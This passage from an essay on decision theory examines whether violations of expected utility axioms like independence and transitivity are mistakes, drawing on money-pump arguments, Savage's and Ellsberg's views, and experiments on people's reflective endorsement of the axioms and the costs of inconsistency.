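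Giving a middling answer when unsure can be sensible, for example when guessing the death toll of an unfamiliar disease. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, take this idea furthest. They asked people how much they would pay for lotteries, and found that the size of the prize affected whether people bid above or below the average payoff, and by how much. Their model explains all of these departures as the best response to an imprecise sense of the numbers, and assumes that people neither like nor dislike risk.

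In this model people are still rational, but in a much weaker sense than in expected utility theory. The model also fits Rabin's argument that people who care about their total wealth should be almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. But Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler's complaint about the rationality assumption applies here too, since an economist could add a new constraint after every failed prediction. Measuring uncertainty separately, as Enke and Graeber did, makes the explanation easier to test, because if it is right, people who are sure of their answers should show less of the anomaly.

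### Anomalies from an algorithm

If experimenters choose problems on which the theory fails, one partial remedy is to have a program search for the anomalies instead. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan, a coauthor of Thaler's, and Rambachan (2024) trained a neural network on people's decisions in nearly 10,000 choices between lotteries, until it predicted new choices better than existing theories did. They then set two programs against each other. One looked for small sets of choices that the network predicted people would make and that expected utility could not explain, while the other tried to find a utility function that fitted them.

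The first program rediscovered the Allais problem and the common ratio effect without being told to look for them. It also found violations of expected utility theory that are not variations on either and that Mullainathan and Rambachan could not find in the literature. Many involve changes in probability that are irrelevant under the theory but that people seem to notice, because a rise from 1 to 10 per cent feels larger than a rise from 41 to 50 per cent. When new participants faced some of these problems for real money, they violated the theory about as often as people do in the two classic problems.

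This answers the suspicion that the violations depend on a couple of examples Allais happened to think of. It doesn't show that they are common, because the program searched for the theory's weak points, as Allais did, and Mullainathan and Rambachan prove that any theory that rules something out has weak points. The network also doesn't separate preferences from mistakes. It was trained on how often people chose each option, so Maria's errors would have led it to predict a common ratio effect too.

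## Why should the axioms be the standard of good choice?

Suppose that some people understand both of Allais's choices, make no slips, and still want A and D. Whether they are making a mistake depends on the reasons for obeying the independence axiom. Many behavioural economists reject the axioms as a description of people but keep them as advice. Thaler, for example, tells students to strive to obey them. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) complain that the field treats the neoclassical model as an unchallenged ideal. They quote the behavioural economist David Laibson: "There is basically only one way to be rational."

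### A buyer who goes round in circles

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it will pay money and get nothing for it. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives an example of how this can happen with three cars.

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

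Suppose Nadia chooses the safer of any two cars unless the other is at least $1,000 cheaper. Car A is safer than B, and B is safer than C. She prefers A to B because B is only $400 cheaper, and B to C because C is only $800 cheaper. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she prefers C to A.

Nadia has a voucher that lets her buy A at the listed price. She accepts a dealer's offer to exchange it for a voucher for C for $10, then pays another $10 to exchange that for a voucher for B, and another $10 to exchange that for a voucher for A. She now has the voucher she started with and $30 less. If she keeps acting on her preferences, a hundred rounds will cost her $3,000. Economists call this a money pump, and Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, trace the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

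Nadia can stop the pump by refusing a trade, but then she is no longer acting on one of her preferences. The argument shows that she can't safely act on all three, but not which one she should give up, or that she loses anything if she never meets such a dealer. It also doesn't show that a transitive rule would serve her better. If she always took the safer car, whatever the price, no dealer could exploit her, but she might pay thousands of dollars for an extra half star.

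The argument also gives less support to the requirement that indifference be transitive. In an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce, a person can't taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next in a long row of ever sweeter cups. But they care about the difference between the first cup and the last. A dealer can't rely on this person to swap one cup for the next, because someone who is indifferent has no reason to swap.

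### A pump for independence

Independence needs a more elaborate argument. Suppose Omar shows the common ratio effect. He prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but he prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. He has a ticket for a draw with a 25 per cent chance of winning $3,000.

Before the draw, a dealer offers, for $1, to change the prize to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Omar would then have a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 overall, so he accepts. If his ticket wins, the dealer offers to change the prize back for another $1. Omar accepts again, because he prefers the certain $3,000, and ends up $2 worse off than if he had ignored the dealer. If his ticket loses, he ends up $1 worse off.

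This pump requires more assumptions than Nadia's. Omar must treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. He must also fail to look ahead, since he would not pay for the first change if he knew he would later reverse it. And after the draw, he must choose as if it had never happened.

The economist Mark Machina challenged the last assumption in 1989. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This violates independence, under which an even mixture of two equally good options is no better than either one. When her daughter wins the toss, her son asks for another toss, because his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister. She answers that he has had his chance. Her preferences take account of a risk that has already passed,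 so nobody can exploit her.

Omar could likewise keep the chance of $4,000 after his ticket wins, because it was part of a gamble he liked. But he would then turn down a certain $3,000 that he would have taken if there had been no draw. Whether this is sensible is almost the same question as whether reason requires independence, so the money pump can't settle it.

### Savage changes his mind, once

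Savage had a more personal reason to accept independence. According to *The Noble Savage* (2010), a post on the blog The Big Questions, Allais announced that Savage must either abandon the axioms or admit to being irrational. Savage did neither, and decided that choosing A and D had been an error.

Savage (1972) explained how in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He used the hundred-ticket version of the problem, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, and set aside tickets 12 to 100, on which the choice makes no difference. Both problems then reduce to the same choice between a certain $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the $500,000, so he switched from D to C, though he still felt some attraction to his original choices.

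Savage compared this to buying a car for $2,134.56. The buyer is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. But the buyer then realises that adding it would be a mistake, because they would never spend $93.85 on a radio for a car they already owned.

Allais could have objected to Savage's first step, which sets aside tickets 12 to 100 because they pay the same in both options. The money is certain in A only because those tickets also pay out, so someone who values certainty has a reason to look at them. The step relies on the independence axiom (Savage's version is the sure-thing principle), which requires people to set aside whatever two options have in common. Savage's reasoning can therefore help people who accept the axiom see that they have broken it, but it gives others little reason to accept it.

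Even for someone who accepts the axiom, it only rules out choosing both A and D. Savage could also have become consistent by choosing B and D, but decided against it as a matter of taste. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) defend Savage's reasoning against the philosopher John Broome's criticism of arguments which assume that people can reason their way to consistency. But they deny that his reasoning supports the view that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's preferences. A scientist who sees someone choose A and D can't tell from the choices alone which one the person would want to change.

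Savage himself did not always revise his choices to fit the axioms. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests they think there are fewer than 30 black balls, and the second suggests they think there are more. Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, which the sure-thing principle forbids. Ellsberg reported that some sophisticated and reasonable people wanted to keep these choices after thinking about the axioms, and that Savage was one of them when last asked.

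### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show ordinary people to be fundamentally irrational. Experimenters judge people's reasoning by the rules of logic and probability, but these rules also need a justification. Cohen thought they could be justified only by organising people's own intuitions about which inferences are sound into a system. He compared this to grammar. Linguists work out the rules of English from what English speakers accept, so they could not discover that English speakers in general don't know English, even though all of them make mistakes. Similarly, Cohen thought that an account of how people should reason has to fit the same intuitions as an account of how they reason at their best.

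Cohen still accepted that an experiment might reveal a genuine illusion or a lack of mathematical training. But the experimenter might also have chosen the wrong rule or misapplied the right one, as the researchers who denied the hot hand did.

His argument is less helpful when people's intuitions conflict. Someone may find independence compelling as a general rule and also find A and D compelling as choices, and Cohen's comparison with grammar doesn't determine which intuition should give way. Theorists have sometimes changed the rule. Berg and Gigerenzer recall that maximising the average payoff was once the standard of rationality, until the St Petersburg game made trouble for it. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average payoff is

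½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, but no sensible person would give up everything they own to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli blamed the rule and not the players, and proposed averaging the logarithm of money instead. If we apply the logarithm to the prizes alone, the game is worth $4.

When Allais found that prudent people's choices conflicted with expected utility, behavioural economists changed their description of how people choose but kept expected utility as the rule for how people should choose. They may have been right to keep it, since more people may accept the independence axiom on reflection than ever accepted the rule of maximising average payoffs. Whether they were right depends partly on what people think, which experimenters have tried to find out.

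### Showing people their own violations

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem with hypothetical money. Those who had violated independence then read an argument like Savage's, those who had obeyed it read an argument like Allais's, and everyone chose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response.

Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people violated the axiom, and 53 per cent of them changed their choices to obey it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 36 per cent switched to A and D after reading Allais's. These changes almost cancelled out, so the share of people violating the axiom stayed at about 41 per cent. Before reading the arguments, about as many people had made the opposite choices, the equivalents of B and C, as had made Allais's.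 Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones, which nobody had defended.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about the rules themselves. The rules were six axioms, including transitivity and independence, illustrated with coloured circles. Participants could adopt a rule, which would then make some choices for them. For example, someone who adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. To check whether participants were agreeing with anything they saw, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, which in this example would give the person C.

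Students adopted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the opposite rules about 10 per cent of the time. But adopting an axiom did not help them follow it. They violated axioms they had adopted in 30 per cent of cases and axioms they had not adopted in 24 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed students each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the gambles they had chosen. The students could change their gambles, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. When the rule was an axiom, they changed their gambles to fit it in 47 per cent of conflicts, dropped it in 13 per cent and left the conflict alone in 37 per cent. When the rule was the opposite of an axiom, they changed their gambles in 20 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by the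 students' own standards.

This conclusion doesn't hold equally for all the axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, analysed the same data one axiom at a time. They found that students deferred to the axiom more than to its opposite only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option must not reverse a person's choice between the first two. A new experiment on this second rule, with 451 people, found the same result with smaller effects.

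The evidence is much weaker for the independence axiom, which Allais attacked. Students changed their gambles in 34 per cent of conflicts with it and left 47 per cent unresolved. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online version, 500 people changed their gambles in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and in 31 per cent of conflicts with its opposite. Some of these people may simply have been following whatever rule was on the screen. Among those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking, 36 per cent changed their gambles and 17 per cent dropped independence. Among those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent.

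Bayle and colleagues suggest that independence may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, the experiment shows neither that people reject the axiom nor that they accept it.

### Is there a rational person inside?

Economists who advise governments sometimes treat violations of the axioms as mistakes and try to work out what people would choose if they didn't make them. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification". They thought it relied on seeing each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they saw no reason to believe that this inner agent exists.

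Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even someone with perfect attention, memory and self-control could want whichever food looks more tempting at the time. Better reasoning would help them get what they want, but wouldn't necessarily give them a fixed ranking of cake and fruit. An economist might therefore be wrong to say that the person in the cafeteria has a true preference, which limited attention or self-control has distorted.

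Nielsen and Rehbeck's students left some conflicts unresolved, as one would expect if some people have no consistent preference to recover. But tiredness may explain some of these cases. When the experimenters charged $1 to choose without the rule's help, students adopted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33 per cent of these conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

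### Consistency or success?

Gigerenzer (2001) argued in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* that researchers should construct a norm for each situation instead of imposing one without regard to its content. In his alternative, ecological rationality, a judgement or rule of thumb is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. Herbert Simon made a similar point by comparing the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors.

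Arkes and colleagues use beliefs about AIDS to show that coherence is not enough. Someone who thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that HIV does not cause AIDS, and a 1 per cent chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who puts the chance that it does at 99.9 per cent, and the chance that it doesn't at 1 per cent, is incoherent but far closer to the truth. The South African government once held a belief like the first person's, and its failure to provide timely treatment led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. This is a good reason not to judge people by coherence alone, but defenders of the axioms can accept it, since the second person would do better still by replacing the 1 per cent with 0.1 per cent.

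A more serious objection is that the best behaviour sometimes violates an axiom such as transitivity. In a model by the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer, an animal uses one unit of energy in each period and starves if its reserves reach zero. At place A, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding two units of food and is safe from predators. The chance of food is 55 per cent at B and 75 per cent at C, but at both places the animal has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed by a predator. When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, out of a maximum of 40, it is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

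This makes sense if the same two places will be available later. An animal that can reach C can feed safely at A for now, because it can recover quickly at C if its reserves run low. An animal with only A and B recovers more slowly, so it has to start using B sooner.

The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who takes nothing when the fruit basket arrives with one apple left, but would take an apple if there were two. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

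A defender of the axioms can answer both examples by describing the options more fully. Feeding at A with C nearby differs from feeding at A with B nearby, and taking the last apple differs from taking one of two. But someone who chooses A and D can give the same answer. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is arguably worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. If economists count the guest's manners as part of the outcome, they need a reason not to count this person's regret. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without considering the person's aims, values or norms.

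Gigerenzer also argues that the axioms don't suit situations in which people can't list everything that might happen. Savage held much the same view, and wrote that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess by considering every possibility in advance. But the Allais problem lists every outcome and its probability, so this objection doesn't excuse violating the axioms there. It is a reason not to assume that people who break the axioms in the laboratory also choose badly in business or marriage.

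### What does inconsistency cost?

If people should obey the axioms because breaking them does harm, the harm should be measurable. Arkes and colleagues (2016) searched for studies that had measured it. Among 107 articles on transitivity and money pumps, they found no demonstration of a person becoming a money pump.

They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. Suppose someone would rather play lottery A than lottery B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. They start with $2 and borrow $3 to buy B for $5. They then swap B for A, sell A for $3 and repay the loan, which leaves them with no ticket and no money.

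One search found 1,036 articles, of which only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost anything. People in these experiments mostly learned quickly to avoid reversals. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33 per cent to about half that after three rounds of trades that exploited them, and to below 5 per cent after the ninth. In another, reversals disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of 54 participants. A search for the costs of responding inconsistently to framing found only some negotiation studies in which deals could affect students' grades.

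Arkes and colleagues then asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought one, an experiment with hypothetical bets, deserved a closer look. They also mention Tversky and Kahneman's game with the green and red die, in which choosing the longer sequence cost students about a dollar each on average.

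Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about the accuracy of a screening test for prostate cancer. Whether a person's estimates were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule had no correlation with whether they were right, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. The figure of four studies out of 1,036 mostly reflects how rarely researchers have looked. Those four also show that reversals can be costly, since people learned to avoid them by losing money. Few people outside a laboratory meet a trader who exploits the same inconsistency several times in an hour, so they are protected from repeated losses but also have less chance to learn to avoid reversals.

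The searches could also miss harm from other kinds of inconsistency. In 2014, Choi's team published a link between consistent choices and household wealth in the Netherlands, based on a test of GARP, which none of the reported search terms covered. Arkes and colleagues set aside a study in which people who did badly on a set of decision problems also took more harmful risks in life, because it had not tied particular violations to losses in the same domain. That requirement is reasonable for judging whether one axiom matters, but it excludes much of the possible evidence from ordinary life.

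Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor published better evidence in 2017. They studied 23,894 employees of an American firm who chose from a large menu of health plans. A plan's deductible is the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts. For nearly every plan with a low deductible, an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible cost less in total, however ill the employee became. Most employees still chose a plan that was bound to cost them more, and the extra they spent was equal to 24 per cent of their premiums.

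These employees broke the rule against dominated choices and lost money whatever happened. People who choose A and D in the Allais problem do neither, because A pays more than B if ticket 1 wins, and D pays more than C if any of tickets 2 to 11 wins.
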